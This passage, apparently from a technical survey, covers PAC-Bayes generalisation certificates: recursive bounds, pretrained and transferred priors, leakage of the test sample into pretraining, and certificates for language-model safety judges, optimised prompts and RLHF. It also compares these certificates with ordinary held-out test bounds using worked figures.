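The split-kl formula makes it possible to separate the contribution of the earlier evidence from that of the latest data. Substituting it into the recursion gives

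B_t = (1 − γ_t)·r⁺ + γ_t·( B_{t−1} + u⁺ − v⁻ ).

The certificate is a weighted average of two upper limits on the same risk. One is r⁺, a split-sample bound computed on the data from stage t onward, with slightly larger logarithmic terms. The other is the previous certificate plus a limit on how much the risk has increased since. The smaller of the two is never above the average, and one can report it without a further penalty because both limits follow from inequalities that the proof already assumes to hold.

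None of the three rates depends on γ_t either, so for classification errors the recursive bound holds for every γ_t at once. Someone evaluating a finished chain can therefore choose γ_t after seeing all the data. The best choice is always 0 or 1, depending on which limit is smaller. The restriction on γ_t still matters for other losses and for other bounds on the excess loss.

In the eight-stage MNIST run, the final posterior misclassifies about 10% of the last 30,000 images, and its KL term relative to the previous stage is about 18 nats. With an allowance for the random draws, these figures give an r⁺ of about 12%. The limit based on the previous certificate is about 19%, and the published 15.8% is halfway between the two. An ordinary split-sample bound would therefore have given the same predictor a tighter certificate than the recursion did. A similar estimate gives about 21% instead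 of 24.2% for eight stages on Fashion-MNIST, and about 24% instead of 32.1% for two stages on MNIST.

The recursion's advantage over the split-sample prior in the experiments therefore comes from better training, not from the evidence the bound retains. The split-sample baseline had the tighter bound, 3.7 points above its test error, compared with 6.1 points for the eight-stage run. But its posterior moved only about 24 nats from its prior and still misclassified 37.1% of the test images. With the same division of the data, the second stage of the two-stage recursion moved about 720 nats and reached a test error of 13.9%.

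The baseline was also weak compared with earlier work. It learned its prior by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound, which penalises moving away from the random initial weights. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had obtained a certificate of 2.8% with the same split of MNIST but a prior trained by ordinary methods. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, the reference network for the excess-loss method, trained normally on half the images, had a certified error of 2.9% on the other half.

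That reference network also explains why the excess-loss method did better than the two-stage recursion. The excess-loss method's posterior had a KL term of 0.035 nats per point, and a direct split-sample bound on its risk would have been above 25%. Bounding its excess loss relative to the reference network lowered the certificate to 19.2%, because the reference's own bound was very tight. The recursion uses the previous randomised predictor as its reference, and in these runs that predictor's certificate was always well above its error rate.

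Earlier evidence is more useful when the last batch is small and the previous certificate is already tight. Suppose a first stage learns from 59,000 points with a KL term of 100 nats, and a second learns from 1,000 more with a KL term of 20. Each predictor errs on 20% of the data, including 1% where the other is correct. With δ = 0.05, the first stage's certificate is 22.5%. The split-sample bound for the second stage uses only the 1,000 new points and gives 30.3%. The recursion gives 29.3% with γ = ½ and 28.0% with γ = 1.

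Data that arrive over time can easily produce such small final batches. Wu and colleagues leave that setting for future work, along with other ways to split the data and choose γ. They also suggest that the recursion could save computing time for methods such as kernel support vector machines, whose training time grows faster than the sample size, since training several small models can take less time than training one large one. For neural networks, they report that the recursion takes about as long as training on all the data at once. They ran their experiments on a laptop.

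Seldin's 2026 textbook states the recursion in a more general form that works with any valid bounds on the first risk and on each excess loss. The underlying identity does not require bounded losses, so this form could cover other kinds of prediction if suitable bounds exist.

### An application to reinforcement learning

*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) applied the recursive bound to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The controllers were trained with actor-critic methods, which use one network to choose the actions and others to estimate how much reward will follow. According to the paper, these methods are not yet widely used in physical systems mainly because there is no adequate way to validate them.

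The experiments used REDQ, an actor-critic method with a group of critics, on five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The certificates used 100 evaluation episodes per controller, and the recursion had two or six stages with γ = ½.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the theorem as easily as image classification. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it typically violates two assumptions of the basic PAC-Bayes bound, bounded losses and independent data. Successive moments in an episode are strongly correlated. The actor-critic paper reduced this correlation by thinning, which keeps only some of the samples. Thinning leaves fewer points for the bound and doesn't generally make them fully independent. An alternative is an inequality designed for dependent data. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) lists versions for martingales,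 Markov chains and sequences whose dependence fades with time.

According to the actor-critic paper, recursion tightens the bounds. But 100 episodes provide little evidence for the early stages, and if the certificates for those stages are loose, the recursion carries part of that looseness into later ones.

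## Priors taken from other tasks and from pretrained models (2014–2026)

Split-sample and recursive bounds divide one sample between shaping the prior and testing the posterior. A pretrained model can shape the prior without using any of that sample, because it was trained on other data. Suppose someone centres a Gaussian prior on a pretrained network's weights, fine-tunes the network on n labelled points, and computes the bound on the same n points. If the pretraining data are independent of those points, the split-sample proof still applies, with the pretraining data in place of S1 and all n points in the denominator. The KL term measures only the change made by fine-tuning, even if pretraining had many stages.

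For the earlier classifier with 10,000 points, a prior 5 standard deviations from the final weights gives a certificate of 6.5% if the prior came from pretraining and 7.2% if learning it used up half the sample.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, point out that the pretrained model must be independent of the sample but can depend on the distribution the sample comes from. A model trained on a million other examples of the same kind is therefore a valid prior, and probably a good one.

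### When the sample has leaked into pretraining

Developers train language models on large parts of the public web, which may include the labelled datasets that researchers use to compute bounds. If the pretraining data included the bound's sample, the prior depends on that sample and the certificate can be false. Even a partial leak can be enough to make it false, and the extreme case is the lookup table that memorises coin-flip labels.

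Suppose a pretrained model misclassifies 20% of new points but has memorised the labels of 2,000 of the 10,000 points in the sample. Its error on the sample is then about 16%. Without fine-tuning the KL term is 0, and with δ = 0.05 the formula gives a certificate of 17.5%, which is below the true risk of 20%. In this example, memorising about 8% of the sample is enough to make the certificate false. A larger sample with the same share of leaked points makes the problem worse, because the bound's margin shrinks while the leaked points still lower the empirical risk by the same amount.

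A union bound can't repair this leak, just as it can't when an earlier run used the sample. If the user knows which points leaked, leaving them out gives a valid bound for new points that are not in the pretraining data. Otherwise, the safest sample is one collected after pretraining ended.

Selecting a base model by its score on the sample is easier to correct for. The usual union-bound penalty is enough if all the candidates existed before the sample was drawn and none was trained on it.

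The case is harder when a developer uses a public benchmark to guide the design of one model after another. The later models depend on the earlier scores, so they are not on any list fixed in advance. A union bound can still cover them if the developer follows a fixed rule for responding to scores. If each of T rounds reveals one of k possible scores, the rule can lead to at most k^T final models, and the penalty is T ln k. Fifty rounds add 231 nats if scores are rounded to whole percentages, or 35 nats if the developer learns only whether each score beat the previous best. But someone who downloads the finished model is unlikely to know the number of rounds or the rule.

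### Learning a prior across tasks

Pentina and Lampert (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, study what can be guaranteed about a future task from earlier tasks, before any data from the future task arrive. They assume that tasks are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, the *task environment*. Each task has its own data distribution and sample, and a fixed learning algorithm turns a prior P and a task's sample into a posterior.

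Their bound treats the prior itself as random. A *hyperprior* H₀ is a distribution over priors, chosen before any data arrive. After T tasks, the learner replaces it with a *hyperposterior* H, which may depend on all the data. For a new task, the learner draws P from H and trains as usual. With m points per task and losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ every H satisfies

expected risk on a new task ≤ average empirical risk + ( 1/√T + 1/(T√m) )·KL(H||H₀) + ( 1/(T√m) )·( sum over t of the average of KL(Q_t||P) ) + c,

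where Q_t is the posterior for task t, the averages are over priors P drawn from H, and c = (1/8 + ln(2/δ))/√T + (1/8 + ln(2/δ)/T)/√m.

The proof uses a change of measure twice. The first use treats whole tasks as data points and priors as predictors, which gives a penalty for KL(H||H₀) that shrinks as the number of tasks T grows. The second pools all Tm points and applies the chain rule, with the draw of P as the first stage and the T training runs as the later stages. A union bound combines the two results.

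As the number of tasks grows, the uncertainty about the environment disappears, but the average KL term within each task still contributes to the bound if m, the number of examples per task, stays fixed. As m grows, the contribution of that KL term disappears, but the uncertainty about the environment remains if the number of tasks stays fixed.

Pentina and Lampert fixed the scale parameter λ in each step in a way that keeps the formula simple but makes it loose. With 100 tasks and δ = 0.05, c alone is at least 0.38. With the best λ for each step, their argument gives the two penalties

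√( [ KL(H||H₀) + ln(2/δ) ] / 2T ) + √( [ KL(H||H₀) + sum of KL terms + ln(2/δ) ] / 2Tm ).

Trying a list of values for λ and taking a union bound over them comes close to this. With 100 tasks of 10,000 points each, 10 nats for the hyperposterior and 20 nats within each task, the hyperposterior penalty is 26 percentage points and the within-task penalty is 3. The hyperposterior penalty is large, despite the million labelled points, because there are only 100 tasks.

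*PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) extends the two-level structure to problems where a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. The posterior changes each round, so the within-task penalty averages KL terms over both rounds and tasks.

Someone who has a labelled sample for the new task doesn't need the upper level. The earlier tasks are independent of this sample, so a prior drawn from H can be used like any pretrained model, and the bound has no KL(H||H₀) term. The bound is valid even if the tasks have nothing in common, although the prior may then be poor and the KL term large. The assumption that tasks come from a common source is needed only for guarantees about tasks that have no data yet.

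### Certificates for language-model judges

Lamb and colleagues computed certificates for judges, which are language models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned five existing safety classifiers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from the Qwen3Guard family.

Their prior gives a weight of about 2^−L to any change to the base model that a file of L bits can describe. The KL term is then about L · ln 2 nats, plus a small allowance for encoding the file's length. The base model adds nothing to this term. If it had to be included, its 8 billion 16-bit weights would add about 89 billion nats.

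Fine-tuning therefore has to produce a very short file. LoRA, a standard method that trains small matrices added to the network's layers, needed between 0.8 and 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and its bounds were always vacuous. Lamb and colleagues' variant, LoRA-GT, trains only one to four numbers per layer, rounds each to 2 or 4 bits, and uses a single scale for all of them. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard with one 2-bit number per layer, the numbers and the scale take 80 bits, or 55 nats.

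The table gives the range over the five models. The certificates hold with probability 95% and apply to one fixed judge.

| Dataset | Examples in the bound | LoRA-GT certificate | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
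| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

The short files make the judges less accurate. On Egida, LoRA-GT made 1.3 to 2 times as many test errors as LoRA with the same base model. On BeaverTails, accuracy fell by 2 to 7 percentage points, mostly from training so few numbers rather than from rounding them.

Lamb and colleagues assumed that the base models were independent of the samples. They write that they are "not aware" of the benchmarks being in the models' training data, and report no check. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes more than 1.19 million training examples, some labelled by people and some synthetic. Its section on data collection breaks them down by language but doesn't list the source datasets, so a reader can't use it to rule out overlap with the benchmarks.

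The Qwen team also tested its models on OpenAI Moderation, which has only one set of 1,680 prompts. Lamb and colleagues used four fifths of these prompts for their bound. If the Qwen team used those scores to choose among versions of the model, the prior depends on the bound's sample. A union bound over 1,000 versions would raise the 25.8% certificate by only about 0.7 percentage points, but it wouldn't help if the prompts were in the training data.

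For Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, the bound uses the official training split, which other developers may also use to train safety classifiers. *ThinkGuard* (2025), for example, describes a classifier trained mainly on BeaverTails. The theorem would not cover a certificate that used this classifier as the base model and its BeaverTails training examples as the sample.

Each certificate also holds only if the prompts and the model being judged stay the same. The responses in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, so the certificate bounds a judge's errors only on that model's responses. Certifying the same judge for another model requires a new labelled sample.

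### Certificates for optimised prompts

People can adapt a model by searching for a better prompt instead of changing its weights. In 2023, Victor Akinwande and others used a language model as the prior over prompts. If the posterior is a single prompt, the KL term is the negative logarithm of the probability the language model assigns to that prompt, so short, natural prompts have small KL terms. The study's bounds were close to the test error, but it used far more data than many prompt writers have.

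In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried to make the bound useful with few examples by giving the language model some text before it scores a prompt. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech in ETHOS, a public dataset of online comments. An automated search ran for 200 steps, usually with the bound as its objective. The bounds have a nominal confidence of 90%, and the table shows them recalculated as if every prompt had been tested on 160 comments.

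| Prompt | Text that shapes the prior | KL term (nats) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | None | 39.6 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 81.8% |
| Handwritten | Task description | 26.9 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 64.4% |
| Optimised for accuracy | Task description | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |
| Optimised for the bound | None | 44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 73.4% |
| Optimised for the bound | Task description | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
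| Optimised for the bound | Fitted to earlier prompts | 28.9 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 58.7% |

The prompt "Is this hate speech?" has the tightest bound because it is very likely given a description of the task. The search that optimized only accuracy found a long definition with a lower training error but a much larger KL term. The differences in test error are small enough to be due to chance.

The choice of formula accounts for part of the looseness. The reported 46.8% matches r + K + √(2rK), where r is the training error and K the complexity term. The formula printed in the paper has 2K in place of K and would give 61%. The kl form gives 37% from the same numbers. However, the theorem assumes a fixed n, and the search tested promising prompts on more comments, so the sample size depended on the data. A union bound over 300 possible sizes would raise the 37% to about 40%.

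The task description was handwritten and contains no labelled comments. The fitted text may depend on labelled comments, because Madras and colleagues optimised it to make four prompts from an earlier run on the same task more likely. Their theorem allows a prior learned from part of the sample if the bound uses only the rest, but they describe no separate data for the earlier run. If that run used the same comments as the bound, the 58.7% is not a valid certificate.

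Gemini also classifies the comments, so it affects the predictors as well as the prior. ETHOS was published in 2022, and Madras and colleagues do not report checking whether Gemini had been trained on it. If it had, the bound would be invalid even with a handwritten prior.

### Bounds for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* reports non-vacuous certificates for controllers in simulated physical tasks. Its bound uses the mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting state has little effect, to account for dependence between successive steps. Two bounds from 2026 for language models contain terms that can't be computed from data.

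Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models on recorded dialogues and synthetic ones, giving each a learned weight. Their bound limits the average number of turns, at most H_max, that the fine-tuned model needs to complete a new task. The prior is centred on the pretrained model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

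expected turns ≤ weighted average turns on the training tasks + C·H_max·√( [ KL(Q||P) + ln(2/δ) ] / n_eff ) + Δ.

The effective sample size n_eff is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 20 of 2,000 dialogues split half the total weight equally and the others split the rest equally, n_eff is about 79. Δ is the largest difference, over all policies considered, between the average number of turns on the weighted tasks and on the target tasks. Δ is unknown, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant C.

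The theorem assumes that the pretrained model is independent of the fine-tuning data. This is plausible for the experiments with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, before the fine-tuning dialogues existed. It is less certain for the experiments with Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B, which used WebShop, a shopping benchmark public since 2022. The theorem also treats the weights as fixed, although the method learns them from data. Each synthetic dialogue begins with the first two steps of a real one, so the two are not independent examples.

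*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well with a reward model learned from people's preferences. RLHF usually penalises the KL divergence between the trained model's responses and a reference model's. The KL term in the PAC-Bayes bound instead compares distributions over weights.

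Their bound limits the gap between the measured objective and the true one by three terms. With n evaluation prompts and k responses per prompt, the sampling error is at most

(1 + 2βτ)·( √(A/2n) + √(A/2nk) ), where A = KL(Q||P) + ln(8/δ).

Here β is the strength of the RLHF penalty, and training clips extreme values of that penalty at τ. The prior must be independent of the evaluation prompts and responses, and Tang and colleagues assume that it is. Picking the best of 100 checkpoints that were fixed before the evaluation gives a KL term of ln 100. With 10,000 prompts, four responses each, rewards from 0 to 1, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is then at most 0.066, compared with at most 0.044 for one checkpoint fixed in advance.

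The other two terms cover the effect of clipping and the reward model's errors. The reward model's errors contribute at most their root-mean-square on its training distribution, multiplied by a coefficient that grows as the trained model's responses move away from that distribution. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and a coefficient of 3, this adds 0.3, far more than the sampling error. Tang and colleagues note that the reward model's true error typically can't be observed from preference labels, and neither a better prior nor more evaluation prompts would reduce it.

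## Whether the certificate says more than a held-out test (2021–2026)

Anyone with labelled data to spare can certify a model without a prior. They set aside N points, train on the rest, and count the model's errors on the N points. If the model errs on a fraction r of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ its risk is at most the largest p that satisfies

kl(r||p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/N.

This is a held-out test bound with the same form as the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, but without the KL term or the ln(2√n) that comes from the exponential moment. An exact binomial calculation, due to John Langford, makes the test bound slightly tighter.

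Dividing ln(1/δ) by a certificate's complexity term therefore gives the number of held-out points that would give an equally tight bound at the same error rate. Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% certificate, for a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, is equivalent to a test on 36 images with one error allowed. Lampert and colleagues' best private prior on MNIST gives the equivalent of about 130 images out of 60,000. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' fully connected MNIST network, with a split-sample prior, gives the equivalent of about 2,500 out of the 30,000 in the bound.

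### The best certificate depends only on the prior's risks

Picard-Weibel and colleagues asked what conditions a prior must meet for a strong certificate to be possible. Their main theorem covers any bound that depends on the posterior only through its average empirical risk and its divergence from the prior. That includes McAllester's bound, Catoni's linear bound and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound.

If we group the predictors by empirical risk and redistribute the posterior's weight within each group in proportion to the prior's, the average empirical risk stays the same and, by Jensen's inequality, the KL term can't increase. Finding the best posterior therefore only requires choosing how much weight to give each value of the empirical risk. So the smallest possible certificate depends only on how the prior spreads its weight over those values. The architecture, the number of parameters and the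 source of the data affect it only through that distribution.

This helps explain why KL terms need not grow with the size of a network, which had puzzled Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. It also means that if true and random labels give the same distribution of empirical risks under the prior, they give the same best certificate. A bound can be good for true labels only if the prior already contains more predictors that fit true labels than fit random ones.

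A second theorem shows that moving the prior's weight to lower risks never makes the best certificate worse. Picard-Weibel and colleagues used this to calculate the least weight that good predictors must have. In the most favourable case, a fraction q of the prior's weight lies on predictors with no training errors, and the other predictors are too poor to contribute. With the best λ, Catoni's bound then gives

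√( [ ln(1/q) + ln(1/δ) ] / 2n ).

A certificate of G therefore requires q to be at least exp(−2nG²)/δ. For G = 1.5%, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.035, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The formal theorem allows for some training errors and has a weaker threshold. It requires a weight of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on predictors with a training error below about 1.65%. (The formula gives 1.67%.)

An uninformed prior can easily fall short of even these tiny weights. Suppose a prior sorts the MNIST digits perfectly into ten groups and then assigns the ten labels in random order. It finds the right order with probability 1/10!, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough. If it instead sorts them into 20 equal groups and labels each group independently, the probability that all 20 labels are right is 10⁻²⁰, which is far too small. Real priors over network weights contain much less information than this. In a very wide and deep network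 with random Gaussian weights, the output hardly depends on the input.

The threshold reflects Catoni's bound more than PAC-Bayes bounds in general. For the prior with 20 groups, a posterior concentrated on the correct labelling has a KL term of 46 nats. Catoni's bound gives a certificate of 2.0%, but the kl form gives 0.09%, because it is much tighter when there are no training errors. With the kl form, a weight of 10⁻³⁹⁰ on error-free predictors would suffice for a certificate of 1.5%. If the good predictors have a training error of 1%, the required weight is about 10⁻²¹. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would lower the requirement but do not calculate by how much. The main theorem is unaffected, since it also covers the kl form.

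PAC-Bayes bounds can still show more than a test of the prior would. In one of the paper's examples, the prior gives equal probability to two predictors. On 500 points, one makes no errors and the other errs half the time. The prior's average error is 25%, but the Gibbs posterior has a certificate of 6.2%. The posterior shifts toward the good predictor based on the data, so the prior only has to include that predictor. For neural networks, nobody knows how to write down a prior over the weights that gives good networks enough probability, so researchers usually train the prior.

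### Fourteen published certificates compared with test bounds

When the prior comes from part of the data, the rest could serve as an ordinary test set. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared test-set bounds with 14 split-sample certificates that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had published in two papers. They calculated each test bound for the prior's centre, as if training had stopped there, using the same points as the PAC-Bayes bound. Both bounds hold with probability 96.5%. The table shows eight of the 14 comparisons.

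| Data and network | Points in the bound | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test bound | Test error of prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Bioresponse | 1,500 | 31.8% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Mammography | 4,473 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
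| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, half for prior | 30,000 | 29.0% | 25.8% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% for prior | 18,000 | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |

The test bound was tighter in 13 of the 14 cases. The comparison is partly hypothetical because it uses the error on the official test set in place of the error on the second part of the training data. The CIFAR-10 rows use a training set size of 60,000 images, but the standard training set has 50,000. Correcting this raises the test bounds by less than 0.1 percentage points and doesn't change which bound is tighter in any of the cases.

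The PAC-Bayes certificate starts at a disadvantage to a held-out test because its ln(2√n) term adds 5.8 nats with 30,000 points, even if the posterior equals the prior. At an error rate of 2% and δ = 0.05, this term alone raises the bound from 2.2% to 2.4%. Training on the second part of the data must lower the error enough to offset both this term and the KL term.

Electricity is the one dataset where the posterior improved on the prior's centre. A certificate of 22.3% from 18,124 points is possible only if the posterior erred on at most about 21% of them, while the prior's centre had a test error of 22.1%. On most of the other datasets, the posterior stayed close to the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrow Gaussians that tight certificates require, since any movement away from a narrow prior adds a large penalty to the bound.

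### A test of the seventh stage

The same comparison is possible for the eight-stage MNIST run of Recursive PAC-Bayes, which ended with a certificate of 15.8%. The distribution from the seventh stage had a test error of 9.9%, and its training never used the last 30,000 images, so they could have served as its test set. Drawing a new network for each image gives 30,000 independent results, so the test bound applies to the randomised predictor.

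If the seventh distribution errs on 9.9% of these images, the test bound at the same 96.5% confidence is about 10.4%, which is 5.4 percentage points below the recursive certificate. This bound comes from applying the test formula to the test error Wu and colleagues reported; they did not publish it themselves. Using it means giving up the eighth stage, which lowered the test error by only 0.2 percentage points.

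Stopping after four stages would have given a better guarantee than the full recursion. The test error at that point was 12.0%, and testing on the 56,250 images not yet used would have given a bound of about 12.4%.

The theorem of Picard-Weibel and colleagues doesn't directly cover the recursive bound, which also depends on how often successive predictors err on the same points. They list other exceptions, including bounds that use the variance of the losses, and recommend pursuing such bounds because they can use more information than the average empirical risk. But in this run, the extra information did not make up for the looseness that the recursion carried forward from its early stages.

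### What a certificate can explain

A common reply is that a tight number was never the aim. Dziugaite and colleagues agree that someone who only wants a tight limit on a classifier's risk should hold out a small test set, but they object that such a test "simply reports that generalization has occurred". If a network generalises because of a favourable property of the data or the training method, a bound that explains its success has to include that property. A bound with a data-dependent prior includes one candidate, namely how well the first part of the data predicts the final weights.

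Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that a split-sample certificate is strong only if the prior already generalises from the first part of the data to the second, and that the bound does not explain why it would. This objection matters more for some experiments than for others. For the convolutional MNIST network with the 1.6% certificate, the KL term was only about 3 nats, so the bound accounts for the small change from prior to posterior but not for the learning that produced the prior. The 11% bound that Dziugaite and colleagues obtained for LeNet-5 is a much weaker guarantee, but it is more informative about ordinary training because its posterior is centred on the weights that gradient descent reached.

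Same-data priors address the objection more directly. Lampert and colleagues bound the information that the prior contains about its own training data, so their certificate covers the whole training process. It also explains the small gap between training and test error: the noise in training hides the influence of each example. This explanation applies only to networks trained with that much noise, which are considerably less accurate than ordinary ones. Their privately trained MNIST network had a training error of 16.4% and a certificate of 24.8%. If its error on new images is also 16.4%, a test on 10,000 images would give a bound of about 17.3% with 95% confidence. Covering the training process therefore adds about 7.5 percentage points to the bound.

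Compression priors are meant to explain generalisation without using data to shape the prior. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a prior that favours networks with short descriptions to obtain tight bounds for neural networks. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes the method as training in a low-dimensional subspace of the weights, then rounding the resulting coordinates and encoding them in as few bits as possible. The length of this encoding determines the KL term, as in the later certificates for language-model judges.

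With 60,000 images and 96.5% confidence, the kl form gives a certificate of 1.5% to a network with no training errors if the network can be described in about 1,300 bits or fewer. If the training error is 1%, the limit for the same certificate is about 70 bits. A network that memorises 60,000 random labels from ten classes typically needs about 199,000 bits. Users can therefore distinguish data with a simple pattern from data without one by using a compression prior, and they don't have to train on part of the sample first.

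This is the most convincing of the three explanations, because it identifies a property of the predictor that the prior favoured before any data were used. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that the prior must put enough weight on good networks when the data contain a signal. But they think the insight comes from the idea of compression, and that the PAC-Bayes bound only turns it into a number. They would prefer bounds that include such ideas directly. The explanation also leaves open why gradient descent finds networks that compress so well.

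### Guarantees for the network in use

A compression bound also applies only to the compressed network. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, point out that there is generally no limit on how much this network's behaviour can differ from the original's. Bounds for randomised predictors have the same problem, because most users deploy one fixed set of weights. A test bound avoids this problem because it applies to whichever model someone tests.

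Than and Phan propose a different kind of bound for unmodified networks, which divides the input space into regions and uses the number of data points in each. For a large vision model with an error of 20% on ImageNet's validation set, this bound gives a certificate of 30%. A test bound from the 50,000 validation images would be about 20.4%.

Bazinet and colleagues instead certify a network through a surrogate, a second model with a good bound of its own. The network can be wrong where the surrogate is right only if the two disagree. The network's risk is therefore at most the surrogate's risk plus the rate of disagreement, and estimating that rate requires only unlabelled data. They compared several ways of certifying the surrogate, using a convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.5% and an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%. The certificates hold with 99%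 confidence.

| Method | MNIST certificate | CIFAR-10 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random subset and tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Than and Phan's bound, without a surrogate | 86.6% | 90.6% |

The test bound again gave the best result. Both the compressed and PAC-Bayes surrogates started from networks pretrained on part of the data. The PAC-Bayes posteriors had KL terms of only 4.7 nats on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, so they too stayed close to their priors. On CIFAR-10, the compression bound favoured surrogates that improved little, if at all, after pretraining.

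If labels are available for the images that measure disagreement, a direct test is much better. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 10,800 images for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR-10, which would give test bounds of about 0.7% and 6.6% if they were labelled. The surrogate is useful when unlabelled data are plentiful and new labels are expensive.

### Learning from a hundred examples

Holding out data does the most harm when there are few examples. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, using model merging, which takes a weighted combination of the parameters of several trained networks. The new task's data determines only the mixing coefficients, so the KL term can be small however large the networks are.

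They started from eight versions of CLIP-ViT-B/32, an image model with about 88 million parameters, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. For each dataset, they merged the seven versions fine-tuned on the other datasets, using 100 labelled examples. Depending on the method, they learned one number, seven numbers (one per version), or 196 (one for each layer of each version). The priors and posteriors were Gaussians over these numbers, and the certificates hold with 95% confidence. The main results cover the five datasets where merging worked.

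With seven numbers and training that minimised the bound, the certificates ranged from 34.5% on MNIST, where the test error was 14.9%, to 77.6% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, where the test error was 64.5%. Kim and colleagues also merged versions of Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, for a range of reasoning tasks. Some of those certificates were below 100% but still useless. On a yes-or-no task about causal judgement, the bound was 65.5%, higher than the 50% error expected from a coin flip.

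They then compared two ways to use a small sample. The first used half the examples to form the prior and the other half to train the posterior and compute the bound. The second used half to train the model and half as a test set. For merging with seven numbers, they report that the first method "usually" gave the better certificate, but they show this only in a graph. They explain that a split-sample prior lets every example contribute to training, including those a test set would hold out.

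Training has to improve the model a lot to have this effect. With 50 points in the bound, their formula has a logarithmic term of 6.9 nats, compared with 3.0 for a test bound. If the model trained on the first half errs on 30% of the second half, its test bound is 47%. Even with a KL term of 0, the PAC-Bayes certificate is lower only if further training brings the error on those 50 points below about 21%. Such a large improvement is more plausible with 100 examples than with 60,000, because doubling a very small training set can improve a model considerably.

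The experiments with 196 numbers also show how the bound works as a training objective. The table gives test errors, with certificates in brackets.

| Training method | EuroSAT | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merging objective | 29.2% (vacuous) | 11.3% (vacuous) |
| Minimise the bound | 47.1% (74.4%) | 34.3% (53.2%) |
| Minimise the bound, prior from half the data | 33.3% (48.3%) | 11.7% (30.9%) |

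Minimising the bound kept the posterior close to a prior that weighted all the networks equally, so the merged model underfitted. Learning the prior from half the data restored most of the accuracy, but test error was still slightly higher than with the ordinary objective on all five datasets. On two of them, the certificate was also looser than with the equal-weight prior. The published certificates imply KL terms of only about 1 nat for the learned priors, so most of the learning again happened before the stage that the bound measures.
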